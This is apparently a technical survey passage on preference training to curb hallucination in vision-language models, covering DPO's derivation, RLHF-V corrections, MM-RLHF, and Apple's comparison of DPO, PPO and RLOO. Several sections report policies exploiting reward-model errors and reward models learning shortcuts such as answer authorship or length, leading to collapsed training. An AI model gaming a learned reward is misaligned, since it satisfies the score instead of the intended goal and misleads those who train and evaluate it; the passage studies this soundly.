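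The reward model's loss suggests another possible reason, beyond those Sun and colleagues suspected. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 points to the score of every answer about kitchens and subtracting 5 from every answer about streets would not change it. Nothing in the training therefore makes scores comparable between prompts, but a filter that ranks answers to thousands of different prompts needs comparable scores. PPO is less exposed to this problem because the critic learns what score to expect for each prompt, and the advantage calculation subtracts that expected score.

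## RLHF-V: offline training on 1,400 human corrections

Adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change which answers are preferred. This property may have made LLaVA-RLHF's reward model a poor data filter, but it also makes it possible to learn from preferences without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) uses it to derive a loss that fits the policy directly to preference pairs.

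Yu and colleagues adapted this loss to human corrections. Their annotators rewrote the hallucinated parts of a model's answers instead of comparing answers. Despite its name, the resulting system, RLHF-V, did not use reinforcement learning. Training on about 1,400 corrections took less than an hour on eight A100 graphics cards, and RLHF-V hallucinated less than LLaVA-RLHF.

### How DPO removes the reward model

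The derivation starts from the same objective as PPO, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. For one prompt x, both terms are averages over the policy's answers, so they combine into

E[ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

Dividing by −β turns this into something to minimise, the average of

log( π(y | x) / ( π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) )

The denominator gives every answer a positive weight. Dividing these weights by their sum, Z(x), produces a probability distribution:

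π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL( π ‖ π* ) − log Z(x), where Z(x) does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the optimal policy.

In the invented kitchen, there is a cup but no bowl on the table. Suppose the model can answer "What is on the table?" in only two ways. The reference model gives "A cup" a probability of 0.4 and "A cup and a bowl" 0.6, and their rewards are 1 and 0, respectively. At β = 0.5 the weights are 0.4 · e² = 2.96 and 0.6, so Z is 3.56 and the optimal policy gives "A cup" a probability of 0.83. This probability would be only 0.45 at β = 5 and almost 1 at β = 0.1.

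A real model can write so many different answers that nobody can compute Z. Solving the last formula for the reward shows how to avoid it:

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

In the example, the first term is 0.37 for "A cup" and −0.63 for the other answer. The second term adds 0.63 to both, which gives back the rewards of 1 and 0. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and both answers in a pair share a prompt and therefore a Z, so the second term cancels. Putting the policy in training, π, in the place of π* gives the DPO loss for one pair:

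−log σ( β · log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − β · log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) )

This is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward in place of a score. Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a force of β times a weight:

weight = σ( implicit reward of y⁻ − implicit reward of y⁺ )

If an annotator preferred "A cup", the loss and the weight at β = 0.5 depend on the policy as follows.

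| Policy's probabilities for "A cup" and "A cup and a bowl" | Implicit reward gap | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 and 0.60 (start of training) | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 and 0.70 | −0.22 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 0.83 and 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

Pairs that the policy still orders wrongly therefore get more weight than pairs it has learned. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make a language model degenerate. With the weighting, DPO did at least as well as PPO in their tests on sentiment, summarization and dialogue, which used text-only models of up to 6 billion parameters.

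DPO's objective is mathematically equivalent to PPO's under ideal conditions that small datasets don't meet. A reward gap of 1 means that 73% of annotators prefer "A cup". If the data contained choices in that proportion, the gradients from the two choices would cancel at the optimal policy. But most datasets record one choice per pair, and the loss on such a pair keeps falling as the gap widens, which moves the policy towards never giving the rejected answer. A larger β only makes the gradient shrink sooner. The loss can even fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, if the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. Because DPO samples no answers during training, it never measures how far the policy's own output has drifted.

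### What a correction adds

Yu and colleagues collected their prompts from Muffin's instruction data and from image-description requests written by GPT-4. Annotators replaced each hallucinated segment in Muffin's answers with text that fits the image. The corrected answer became y⁺ and the original y⁻. The corrected answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 changed segments. Objects accounted for 41% of the corrections, positions for 20%, numbers for 17% and attributes such as colour for 10%.

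An example from Yu and colleagues shows why they preferred corrections to rankings. One description of a clock tower gives the time as 11:50 and another as about 11:20, but the clock reads 15:26. Each description also has other errors, including the colours of some flags in one and their position in the other. Annotators would have trouble ranking the two, and either ranking would reward a wrong time. The correction gives the right time and shows which words were wrong.

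A correction also removes most of the accidental differences between two answers. In the introduction's kitchen example, the short description wins the comparison. A corrector would instead take the long one, delete the bowl and change the refrigerator to the oven. The preferred answer would mention all eight real objects and nothing false. It would also have nearly the same length and style as the rejected one, so neither could explain the preference. Each label takes more work, since the annotator must find every error and write the replacement. Yu and colleagues don't report how long this took.

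Their variant of the loss, dense DPO, gives the changed words extra weight. Ordinary DPO computes an answer's log-probability by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Dense DPO uses

log π(y | x) = (1/N) · [ sum over unchanged tokens of log p + γ · (sum over changed tokens of log p) ]

where p is the token's probability given the image, the prompt and the preceding tokens, and N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of changed ones. RLHF-V uses γ = 5. In a 20-token answer with two changed tokens, those two make up 10% of the ordinary sum but 10/28, or 36%, of the dense one. Dividing by N keeps long answers from getting higher scores. It also turns the sum into an average, which makes implicit rewards smaller, so RLHF-V's β of 0.5 represents a weaker restraint than the same β would in ordinary DPO.

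The extra weight made little difference. Human judges found a hallucinated object in 21.9% of answers both with dense DPO and with ordinary DPO on the same corrections. The share of answers with any hallucination was 55.5% with dense DPO and 57.5% with ordinary DPO, a difference of three answers out of 146. Dense DPO led to fewer position errors but more number errors. The extra weight probably mattered little because the two answers in a pair are identical up to the first correction. Their token probabilities up to that point are therefore equal and cancel in the ordinary loss, so much of the training signal already falls on the corrected words even without γ.

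### What the corrections achieved

RLHF-V's training began with supervised fine-tuning on VQAv2, followed by dense DPO. The 34.8% reduction in hallucination rate reported in the paper's abstract is measured from the original Muffin to the finished model.

| | Muffin | Muffin after VQAv2 only | RLHF-V | LLaVA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a hallucinated object (human judges) | 33.6% | 34.3% | 21.9% | 37.7% |
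| Answers with any hallucination (human judges) | 74.7% | 65.1% | 55.5% | 72.6% |
| MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination (human judges) | 68.8% | 58.3% | 52.1% | 65.6% |
| Object HalBench, answers with a hallucinated object | 50.5% | not reported | 12.2% | 38.1% |
| Object HalBench, hallucinated share of mentioned objects | 24.5% | not reported | 7.5% | 18.9% |

The 34.8% is the relative reduction in the first row, from 33.6% to 21.9%, or from 49 to 32 of the test's 146 answers. Such a small test has a wide margin of error, but the rate also fell on Object HalBench, which has 300 images, and by much more.

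The VQAv2 column separates the effect of the corrections from that of the supervised data. The supervised data had no effect on object hallucinations, so the whole improvement came from the corrections. For hallucinations of all types, each stage lowered the rate by 9.6 percentage points. Attributing the full difference between RLHF-V and the original Muffin to DPO would therefore make its effect on this broader measure look twice as large as it was.

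RLHF-V's low hallucination rates may also be partly due to its saying less. Yu and colleagues did not measure how much of each image's content the answers covered. GPT-4V's answers mentioned 2.1 times as many objects as RLHF-V's. This probably explains why slightly fewer of RLHF-V's Object HalBench answers contained a hallucination (12.2% against 13.6%), although the two models hallucinated nearly the same share of the objects they mentioned. RLHF-V also scored lower than Muffin on LLaVA-Bench, with 75.3 against 79.7 for detailed description and 91.6 against 97.7 for complex reasoning. However, GPT-4 rated RLHF-V's MMHal-Bench answers as more informative than Muffin's. RLHF-V's answers may therefore have lost a little detail, but they evidently did not become empty.

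Yu and colleagues also argue that the corrections made the model less prone to naming objects that are typical of a scene but absent from the image. For common living-room objects, RLHF-V's hallucination rate rose from 5.5% across all test images to 8.0% in living rooms, while LLaVA-RLHF's rose from 23.7% to 34.5%. RLHF-V's increase is smaller in percentage points, but both rates rose by about 45%. In street scenes, RLHF-V's rate doubled, while LLaVA-RLHF's rose by about a quarter. RLHF-V hallucinated these objects much less often everywhere, but it was still more likely to hallucinate them in scenes where they are typical.

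### Does this show that DPO beats PPO?

In Yu and colleagues' evaluation, RLHF-V outperforms LLaVA-RLHF on every reported hallucination measure while using about a seventh as many labels. However, the two systems differ in much more than their training algorithm.

| | RLHF-V | LLaVA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | dense DPO, offline | PPO, online |
| Image encoder | BEiT-3, 448 × 448 pixels | CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 × 336 pixels |
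| Language model | Vicuna v1.0, 13B | Vicuna v1.5, 13B |
| Human labels | 1,400 corrections | 10,000 comparisons |
| Whose answers people labelled | Muffin's | LLaVA's |
| Supervised data added before preference training | VQAv2 | VQAv2, A-OKVQA, Flickr30k |
| Parameters trained | all | LoRA corrections |
| Extra help for the reward | none | captions, correctness rules, length penalty |

Any of these could account for a large part of the gap. LLaVA 1.5, for example, has the same language model as LLaVA-RLHF and had no preference training at all, yet only 61.0% of its answers contained a hallucination, 11.6 points fewer than LLaVA-RLHF's. Better supervised training was evidently worth about two thirds of the 17-point gap between RLHF-V and LLaVA-RLHF. Yu and colleagues also did not test the supervised model from which LLaVA-RLHF's PPO run started, so their results don't show how much PPO itself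 changed on these measures. (On Sun and colleagues' own benchmark, PPO left the hallucination rate about where it was.)

Yu and colleagues also trained their model on the 2,200 LLaVA-RLHF comparisons about hallucination instead of the corrections. Training on just 200 corrections gave a similar hallucination rate. Both runs were offline, so PPO can't explain the elevenfold difference in the number of labels, which suggests that much of RLHF-V's advantage came from the kind of label. The test still favours the corrections somewhat, because they apply to Muffin's own answers and the comparisons apply to LLaVA's.

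The reverse transfer was weaker. When Yu and colleagues applied their data and method to LLaVA, the share of its answers containing a hallucination fell by a relative 5.9%, compared with 26% for Muffin, although the number of hallucinated segments fell by 13.8%. Corrections of one model's mistakes may help another model less. Later experiments on the source of the answers examine this directly.

The comparison between RLHF-V and LLaVA-RLHF is therefore very weak evidence that DPO is better than PPO. It is much better evidence that a few hundred precise labels can be as effective as thousands of comparisons. RLHF-V also shows how little compute an offline run needs. It made seven passes over 1,400 pairs in batches of 32, or about 300 updates, in fewer than eight GPU-hours.

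### The same labels for DPO and for a reward model

A few months before RLHF-V, *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2023) made a cleaner comparison, though not with PPO, by using one base model, InstructBLIP, and one set of labels in two ways. InstructBLIP wrote four descriptions for each of 4,000 COCO images, and ten annotators marked the parts of each description as accurate, inaccurate or "analysis", meaning subjective interpretation.

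Their offline method, fine-grained DPO, has no preference pairs. It treats each marked segment separately, with the loss

−log σ( β · log( π(segment) / π_ref(segment) ) )

for an accurate segment, and the same loss with the sign of the log-ratio reversed for an inaccurate one. This makes annotation simpler, because nobody has to write a better answer, but it gives up part of DPO's justification. With only one segment in the loss there is no second Z to cancel the first, so the method in effect takes zero as the boundary between good and bad. Yu and colleagues criticised it for a more practical reason: the model learns that a segment is wrong but not what it should have written instead.

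Gunjal and colleagues also used the labels to train a reward model, starting from InstructBLIP's weights, to classify each sentence. They then sampled 16 or 64 descriptions per image and kept the one with the best score. This method, called rejection sampling or best-of-n, leaves the policy unchanged. They used it to approximate what reinforcement learning with the same reward model might achieve.

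| InstructBLIP variant | Accurate share of descriptive words (human judges) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 71% |
| Fine-grained DPO | 83% |
| Fine-grained DPO, with random sampling at temperature 1 | 75% |
| Best of 16 | 82% |
| Best of 64 | 87% |
| Worst of 64 | 53% |

The inaccurate share thus fell from 29% to 17% with DPO (a 41% reduction) and to 13% with the best of 64 (55%). On the 50 test images, DPO and the best of 16 were practically equal. But rejection sampling must generate all its candidates for every answer, so the best of 64 takes 64 times as much computation per answer, while DPO adds none after training. The result is encouraging for online methods because it shows that the reward model could identify better answers among the policy's own. It doesn't show that PPO would also have reached 13%, because a policy under training can exploit a reward model's errors much more thoroughly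 than a choice among 64 samples can. Gunjal and colleagues left reinforcement learning for future work.

When Gunjal and colleagues also marked analysis as undesirable in the offline loss, accuracy fell to 70%, slightly below the original model's. InstructBLIP often ended its descriptions with a sentence of analysis. They suspect that making this sentence less likely led the model to keep describing after it had run out of accurate things to mention. Even the successful version produced slightly more generic descriptions, which the accuracy measure doesn't penalise.

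### More labels, broader aims

Annotating by hand at this level of detail is slow, so Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) automated it in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*. They trained a detector on a small set of sentence-level labels from proprietary models. Their pipeline then finds hallucinated sentences and rewrites them to make preference pairs. Their version of DPO gives more weight to severe hallucinations.

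*MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used far more human labelling than RLHF-V. More than 50 annotators worked for two months on about 30,000 prompts covering images, video and safety. They scored answers from large models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2-VL-72B for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, and then ranked them. If all the answers were poor, the annotators wrote a correct one, and if all were good, they made a worse one by inserting errors. Image prompts that called for long answers took more than eight minutes each on average. The rankings yielded over 120,000 preference pairs, about 85 times the number of corrections in RLHF-V.

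Despite the name, this system also trains offline. It uses DPO with a β that depends on how clearly one answer beats the other. If a separate reward model scores the preferred answer δ points higher, then

β(δ) = β₀ · ( 1 + w · (1 − e^(−kδ)) )

With default values β₀ = 0.1 and w = k = 0.5, a pair with a margin of 2 has a β of 0.132, and β cannot exceed 0.15 for any pair. Since β multiplies the gradient, clear preferences carry more weight than near-ties at the start of training. An additional supervised loss stabilises training.

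For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a much stronger model than Muffin, the training brought large improvements in conversation and safety but small ones in hallucination.

| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Object hallucination, share of answers (CHAIRₛ) | 44.0% | 41.7% |
| Object hallucination, share of mentions (CHAIRᵢ) | 8.5% | 7.7% |
| MMHal-Bench, share of answers with a hallucination | 38.5% | 38.5% |
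| MMHal-Bench score (0 to 6) | 3.22 | 4.08 |
| WildVision win rate (open conversation) | 15.2% | 37.2% |
| Unsafe behaviour, average rate | 40.2% | 13.9% |

The share of answers with a hallucinated object fell by only 5% in relative terms, compared with 76% for RLHF-V on a similar test, though Zhang and colleagues count hallucination among the areas of notable improvement. The starting rate was 44%, so it could have fallen much further. On MMHal-Bench, the score rose considerably but the hallucination rate did not change, a more extreme form of the pattern in LLaVA-RLHF. Two smaller models also improved only slightly. The MMHal-Bench hallucination rate fell from 49.0% to 46.3% for the model with 0.5 billion parameters and stayed near 55% for the one with about 1 billion.

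The amount of human labelling is therefore a poor predictor of how much hallucination offline training removes. The most obvious explanation is that the datasets have different purposes. Every RLHF-V pair differs in hallucinated content and little else, while an MM-RLHF ranking combines accuracy with helpfulness and ethics. Only about a third of MM-RLHF's prompts are image questions that call for long answers. Its answers also came from other, mostly larger models, so many rejected answers contain mistakes that the trained model might never make.

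Zhang and colleagues also tried pairs from the model's own answers. They sampled eight answers per prompt and ranked them with reward models, but the results were far worse than with the human-ranked pairs. This doesn't settle which source of answers is better, because the two sets of pairs also differed in whether humans or reward models ranked them. They attribute the failure partly to weak reward models and partly to hard multiple-choice and science questions, on which all eight answers were sometimes wrong. For long descriptions, where most hallucination occurs, they found that sampling usually produced at least one reasonably good answer.

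## Apple's comparison of DPO, online DPO, PPO and RLOO on one model

LLaVA-RLHF and RLHF-V started from different base models, which could explain part of the gap between them. Amirloo and colleagues at Apple avoided this problem by using LLaVA 1.6-7B in every experiment. They trained it with DPO, online DPO, PPO and RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm without a critic.

Apple's paper is also the best-documented report of unstable PPO training in a vision-language model. The policy's answers collapsed during training with one reward model, while training with another was stable but did not reliably beat DPO. The PPO and DPO runs behind that second result learned from different labels, which weakens the comparison.

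Amirloo and colleagues measured hallucination with POPE and MMHal-Bench-V, their version of MMHal-Bench in which the judge receives the image. They also report coverage and use LLaVA-Bench to measure helpfulness. They left out CHAIR because they found it too noisy, so none of the scores below is a hallucination rate. MMHal-Bench-V has only 96 questions. If individual ratings typically vary by about two points, the average has a standard error of about 0.2, so a gap of 0.1 between two models means little. LLaVA-Bench is noisy too. The untrained model scores 80.85 in most of the paper's tables and 78.96 in another.

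### What DPO learned from three datasets

The labels came from three public datasets. One is a larger release of the RLHF-V corrections, with about 5,700 pairs instead of 1,400.

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) built the second, POVID, without human labellers in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*. They used 17,000 answers from LLaVA's instruction data as the preferred answers and had GPT-4V insert plausible errors to make the rejected ones. In one pair, the preferred answer describes two men in a small boat, and the rejected answer adds fishing poles.

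The third dataset is VLFeedback, which *Silkie* (2023) introduced. It has 80,000 prompts with answers from 12 vision-language models, and GPT-4V judged which answers were better. About 37% of the answers came from GPT-4V itself.

Amirloo and colleagues ran DPO on each full dataset and on a random 5,000 pairs from each.

| DPO trained on | POPE | MMHal-Bench-V | LLaVA-Bench | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
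| Nothing (LLaVA 1.6-7B) | 86.40 | 2.75 | 80.85 | 68.13% |
| POVID, 17,000 pairs | 88.09 | 3.07 | 78.63 | 73.48% |
| POVID, 5,000 | 88.18 | 2.93 | 81.89 | 71.80% |
| VLFeedback, 80,000 prompts | 81.84 | 2.99 | 90.75 | 66.67% |
| VLFeedback, 5,000 | 86.31 | 3.00 | 83.10 | 68.03% |
| RLHF-V, 5,700 | 83.86 | 3.26 | 70.58 | 64.26% |
| RLHF-V, 5,000 | 84.39 | 3.35 | 72.09 | 64.68% |

Every dataset raised the MMHal-Bench-V score, but their other effects differed a lot. The human corrections raised it most, but coverage fell by about four points and LLaVA-Bench by ten, so part of the gain probably came from the model saying less. POVID raised coverage. VLFeedback made the model far more helpful as judged by GPT-4, enough to overtake the 34B model of the same family without such training, but the full dataset also lowered the POPE score by 4.6 points. Changing only the labels, with the same algorithm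 and model, can shift POPE by six points and LLaVA-Bench by twenty, so any comparison of algorithms has to use the same labels.

### RLOO replaces the critic with other answers

RLOO stands for REINFORCE leave-one-out. REINFORCE is a simple algorithm from 1992 that samples an answer and changes its probability in proportion to its reward. On its own this is noisy. If all rewards happen to be positive, every sampled answer gets a push upwards, including the bad ones. It helps to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward that the policy normally earns on that prompt. PPO trains a critic to supply this estimate. RLOO samples k answers to the same prompt and gives each one the average reward of the others as its baseline:

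Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (sum of the other k − 1 rewards) / (k − 1)

Here Rᵢ is the reward model's score for answer i minus the KL penalty for the whole answer. Suppose the policy gives four answers to "What is on the table?" in the invented kitchen, which has a cup but no bowl. The rewards are also invented.

| Answer | Reward after KL cost | Average of the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cup and bread | 0.9 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
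| A cup | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| A cup and a bowl | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| A bowl | −0.9 | 0.3 | −1.2 |

Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. "Cup" appears in two answers that become more likely and one that becomes less likely, so on balance it becomes more likely. "Bowl" appears only in answers that become less likely. RLOO therefore separates good words from bad ones by comparing answers, without estimating the value of each partial sentence. But if all four answers mention the bowl and earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing about the bowl from that prompt.

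The baseline leaves out the answer's own reward because a baseline that doesn't depend on the answer cannot bias the gradient. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) lists the unbiased gradient and lower memory use as RLOO's advantages. Without a critic, only three models have to fit in memory. The leave-one-out advantage equals k/(k − 1) times the difference between an answer's reward and the average of the whole group, so RLOO is closely related to GRPO. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the two differ in practice mainly in where they apply the KL penalty and whether they use PPO's clipping.

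Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied RLOO to language models and argued that PPO's machinery addresses a problem that pretrained models hardly have. PPO's limit on updates affected less than 5% of the loss in their runs, and removing it made no meaningful difference. On three text-only combinations of model and dataset, GPT-4 preferred the RLOO-trained models' answers to reference answers 77.9%, 43.7% and 64.1% of the time, compared with 67.6%, 29.2% and 32.0% for PPO and 66.6%, 39.0% and 61.9% for DPO. These results may understate what PPO can do. Its answers in the last combination had shrunk to an average of 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO, which looks like a failed run.

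### Online DPO and mixed DPO

Online DPO keeps DPO's loss and changes where the pairs come from. At each step:

1. The policy writes two answers to a prompt.
2. A judge, usually a larger model, picks the better one.
3. The program updates the policy with the ordinary DPO loss on that pair.

The updated policy then generates the next pair of answers. During the update, the program treats the two answers as fixed text, as if they came from a dataset.

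Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, proposed online DPO to deal with two mismatches between offline DPO's training data and the model being trained. The answers in a dataset often come from a different model, and even when they don't, the policy moves away from them as it learns. On text summarisation, offline DPO's win rate against the starting model dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO's kept rising. When human raters compared four systems, they preferred online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, and the two reinforcement learning systems 3% and 6%, with ties making up the rest. But people labelled the offline pairs, while a large language model, PaLM 2-L, labelled the online ones, so the gain may partly come from the different labeller.

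Apple's version has the same complication. For online DPO, the judge was LLaVA 1.6-34B, which saw the image, the prompt and both answers and was told to choose the answer with less hallucination. The offline labels came from GPT-4V or from people. Online DPO also needs many more labels. Amirloo and colleagues tried three, five and seven passes over the data, which for POVID's 17,000 prompts means about 50,000 to 120,000 judgements by the 34B model.

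Mixed DPO combines the two losses. The policy learns from the dataset's pairs and from freshly sampled ones in the same run.

### The reward models failed outside their own dataset

PPO and RLOO need a reward model. Amirloo and colleagues trained several, all starting from LLaVA models, and tested each on pairs held out from all three datasets. They ran the same test on the online DPO judge and on the 7B model acting as a judge. Both judges relied on written instructions and had no training on preference pairs. The table gives the share of pairs in which each model chose the preferred answer.

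| Preference pairs used in training | Model | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on RLHF-V | Tested on POVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | LLaVA 1.5-7B | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| RLHF-V | LLaVA 1.5-7B | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| POVID | LLaVA 1.6-7B | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| POVID and RLHF-V | LLaVA 1.6-7B | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| VLFeedback | LLaVA 1.6-7B | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| none | LLaVA 1.6-7B as judge | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
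| none | LLaVA 1.6-34B as judge | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The scores below 0.5 are the most informative. A reward model that had learned nothing transferable would score about 0.5 on another dataset, so a score of 0.12 means that the model consistently applied a rule that was usually wrong for that dataset. Amirloo and colleagues suggest that the models learned to recognise who wrote an answer. In POVID, the preferred answer is the original and the rejected one is GPT-4V's edit, whereas in RLHF-V the original is rejected in favour of a human edit. A model can therefore prefer the unedited text without checking the image, and it will be right almost everywhere in POVID and wrong in RLHF-V.

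Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, repeated the test on a newer model, InternVL2-8B, with and without images. A reward model trained and tested on POVID without images still chose correctly in 99.5% of pairs, compared with 100% with images. On RLHF-V, accuracy was 85.5% without images and 87.0% with them. The POVID model trained with images scored 47.8% on RLHF-V and 60.0% on VLFeedback, so it also failed to transfer.

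Li and colleagues did not reproduce the complete reversal. Their RLHF-V model got 75.0% on POVID, where Apple's got 12%. So recognising the author can't fully explain the results, at least not for every base model. Answer length is another possible explanation. The preferred answer is the longer one in 31.5% of POVID's training pairs and in 67.8% of RLHF-V's. Ignoring ties, a rule that always picks the shorter answer would be right about 68% of the time on POVID and 32% on RLHF-V, close to the 0.34 of Apple's LLaVA 1.6 model. But length can't explain an accuracy of 99%, and text-only models stayed accurate when Li and colleagues balanced the lengths. In the POVID pairs they examined, GPT-4V's insertions often added description that the question hadn't asked for, and the models had learned to penalise that.

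The two judges at the bottom of Apple's table did much better across datasets. The same 7B model scored 0.53 on RLHF-V after reward training on VLFeedback, but 0.82 with instructions alone. A judge that always preferred edited or unedited text, or long or short answers, would not do well on both POVID and RLHF-V, so these two were probably using the image. Reward training seems to have replaced some of that ability with shortcuts. However, these pairs are fairly easy, and VL-RewardBench found that judges do much worse on harder ones.

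### With the POVID reward model, PPO and RLOO both collapsed

For reinforcement learning, Amirloo and colleagues started both the policy and the reward models from LLaVA 1.6-7B and took images and prompts from POVID. The policy trained on answers it generated itself, not on POVID's, and all its feedback came from the reward model.

| Training | Source of labels | Source of prompts | POPE | MMHal-Bench-V | LLaVA-Bench | Coverage |
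|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | 86.40 | 2.75 | 80.85 | 68.13% |
| PPO | POVID | POVID | collapsed | | | |
| RLOO | POVID | POVID | collapsed | | | |
| PPO | VLFeedback | POVID | 87.54 | 3.09 | 80.17 | 67.19% |
| RLOO | VLFeedback | POVID | 87.17 | 2.72 | 78.72 | 64.57% |
| DPO | POVID | POVID | 88.09 | 3.07 | 78.63 | 73.48% |
| DPO | VLFeedback | VLFeedback | 81.84 | 2.99 | 90.75 | 66.67% |

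PPO itself is unlikely to have caused the collapse, though people cite this result as evidence that multimodal PPO is unstable. RLOO has no critic and collapsed too, so a badly trained critic can't be the common cause. Both algorithms trained stably when the reward model was trained on VLFeedback, with the same policy and prompts, so the reward is the likely cause here. Other multimodal runs have failed for other reasons. The collapse also implies that starting the reward model from the policy, as Sun and colleagues recommended, is not enough to keep training stable.

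The POVID reward model could fail because it was trained to distinguish answers in LLaVA's instruction data from GPT-4V's edits of those answers. The policy's own answers come from neither source, and they differ from one another in ways the reward model wasn't trained to score. PPO will reinforce whatever raises the score, even if that is only the absence of patterns typical of GPT-4V's writing.

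The same kind of reward model does less harm when it only chooses among finished answers. Li and colleagues had their POVID model pick the best of 64 answers from InternVL2-8B. The MMHal-Bench-V score rose from 3.26 to 3.43, but the LLaVA-Bench score fell from 73.3 to 69.6. The VLFeedback model raised both scores, to 3.70 and 80.5.

Amirloo and colleagues offer two reasons why VLFeedback worked better. It is much larger, and it contains rankings of answers that models produced, which are the kind of answers a reward model has to judge during PPO. Li and colleagues' results favour the second reason. A reward model they trained on only 3,000 of VLFeedback's prompts averaged 78.8% on the other two datasets, against 79.3% with the full 79,000. The POVID model averaged 53.9% after training on 16,000. They did not run PPO with any of these models, so their results show how well the reward models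 judge answers but are only indirect evidence about stability.

As a partial remedy, they trained a second, text-only reward model alongside the first and gave more weight to the pairs that the text-only model got wrong, since those pairs require the image. This raised average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%. It also raised the POVID model's best-of-64 score on MMHal-Bench-V from 3.43 to 3.71, level with VLFeedback. Even so, the belief that reward models don't work well for images has lasted. *DA-DPO* (2026), a method for weighting preference pairs by difficulty, still argues that multimodal reward models are vulnerable to reward hacking, and cites Sun and colleagues' 2023 experiment.

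PPO appears to have done better than RLOO in the stable runs, but the two used very different settings. RLOO's learning rate was about 21 times PPO's, and its batch size was 256 instead of 32. If both batch sizes count prompts, RLOO made about 130 updates and PPO about 1,600. Amirloo and colleagues conclude that neither algorithm was clearly better.

### More reward did not mean fewer hallucinations

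Amirloo and colleagues also report that models trained with a larger β, which stayed closer to the reference model, did better on the benchmarks than the models with the highest rewards. The paper mentions this only in a footnote and gives no numbers. The result suggests that the reward model was useful at first but became misleading once training moved the model too far from the reference model.

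For RLOO, the best value was β = 0.4, which restrains the policy strongly. Apple had rescaled the rewards to a standard deviation of 1, so if the policy makes an answer 12 times as likely as the reference model does, the KL penalty lowers the answer's reward by 0.4 · log 12, or about one standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that many newer programs for training models to reason turn the KL penalty off, but their reward usually comes from checking an answer against a known solution, which is harder to exploit than a learned score.

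A similar pattern appears in their offline experiments, where they tried two alternatives to DPO called IPO and SLiC. Let h be the amount by which training has widened the log-probability gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, compared with the reference model. In the form that Guo and colleagues give, the losses for one pair are

DPO: −log σ( βh)

IPO: ( h − 1/(2β) )²

SLiC: max( 0, 1 − βh )

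DPO's loss keeps falling as h grows. SLiC stops increasing h once it reaches 1/β, and IPO moves h toward 1/(2β) from either side. Apple used β between 0.8 and 1.0 for IPO, which puts the target between 0.5 and 0.63, so reaching it less than doubles the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one. For SLiC, Apple used β between 0.02 and 0.2, so the limit on h is between 5 and 50.

| Trained on POVID with | MMHal-Bench-V | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Coverage |
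|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.75 | 80.85 | 43.94 | 68.13% |
| DPO | 3.07 | 78.63 | 40.60 | 73.48% |
| SLiC | 3.15 | 81.99 | 41.51 | 74.32% |
| IPO | 3.11 | 82.34 | 43.99 | 69.81% |

IPO reached the same hallucination score as the others and preserved the model's score on MM-Vet, a test of knowledge and visual reasoning, while DPO and SLiC lowered that score. IPO also improved coverage less. Reducing hallucination in these runs evidently did not require moving the model far from its starting point.

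### PPO and DPO on the same labels

Amirloo and colleagues conclude that even with the better reward model, they could not reliably outperform "a much simpler DPO baseline". PPO's 3.09 and DPO's 3.07 on MMHal-Bench-V are indistinguishable, their POPE scores differ by half a point, and DPO's object coverage is six points higher. But the DPO baseline learned from POVID's pairs, which Zhou and colleagues designed to reduce hallucination, whereas PPO's reward model learned from VLFeedback's general judgements of quality.

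The algorithms can be compared on the same labels with two datasets, POVID and VLFeedback. With POVID, the prompts are also the same, and DPO wins outright because PPO collapsed. With VLFeedback, PPO does better on hallucination, scoring 5.7 points higher on POPE and slightly higher on MMHal-Bench-V. PPO also scores slightly higher on coverage, while DPO scores 10.6 points higher on LLaVA-Bench and 3.3 higher on MM-Vet.

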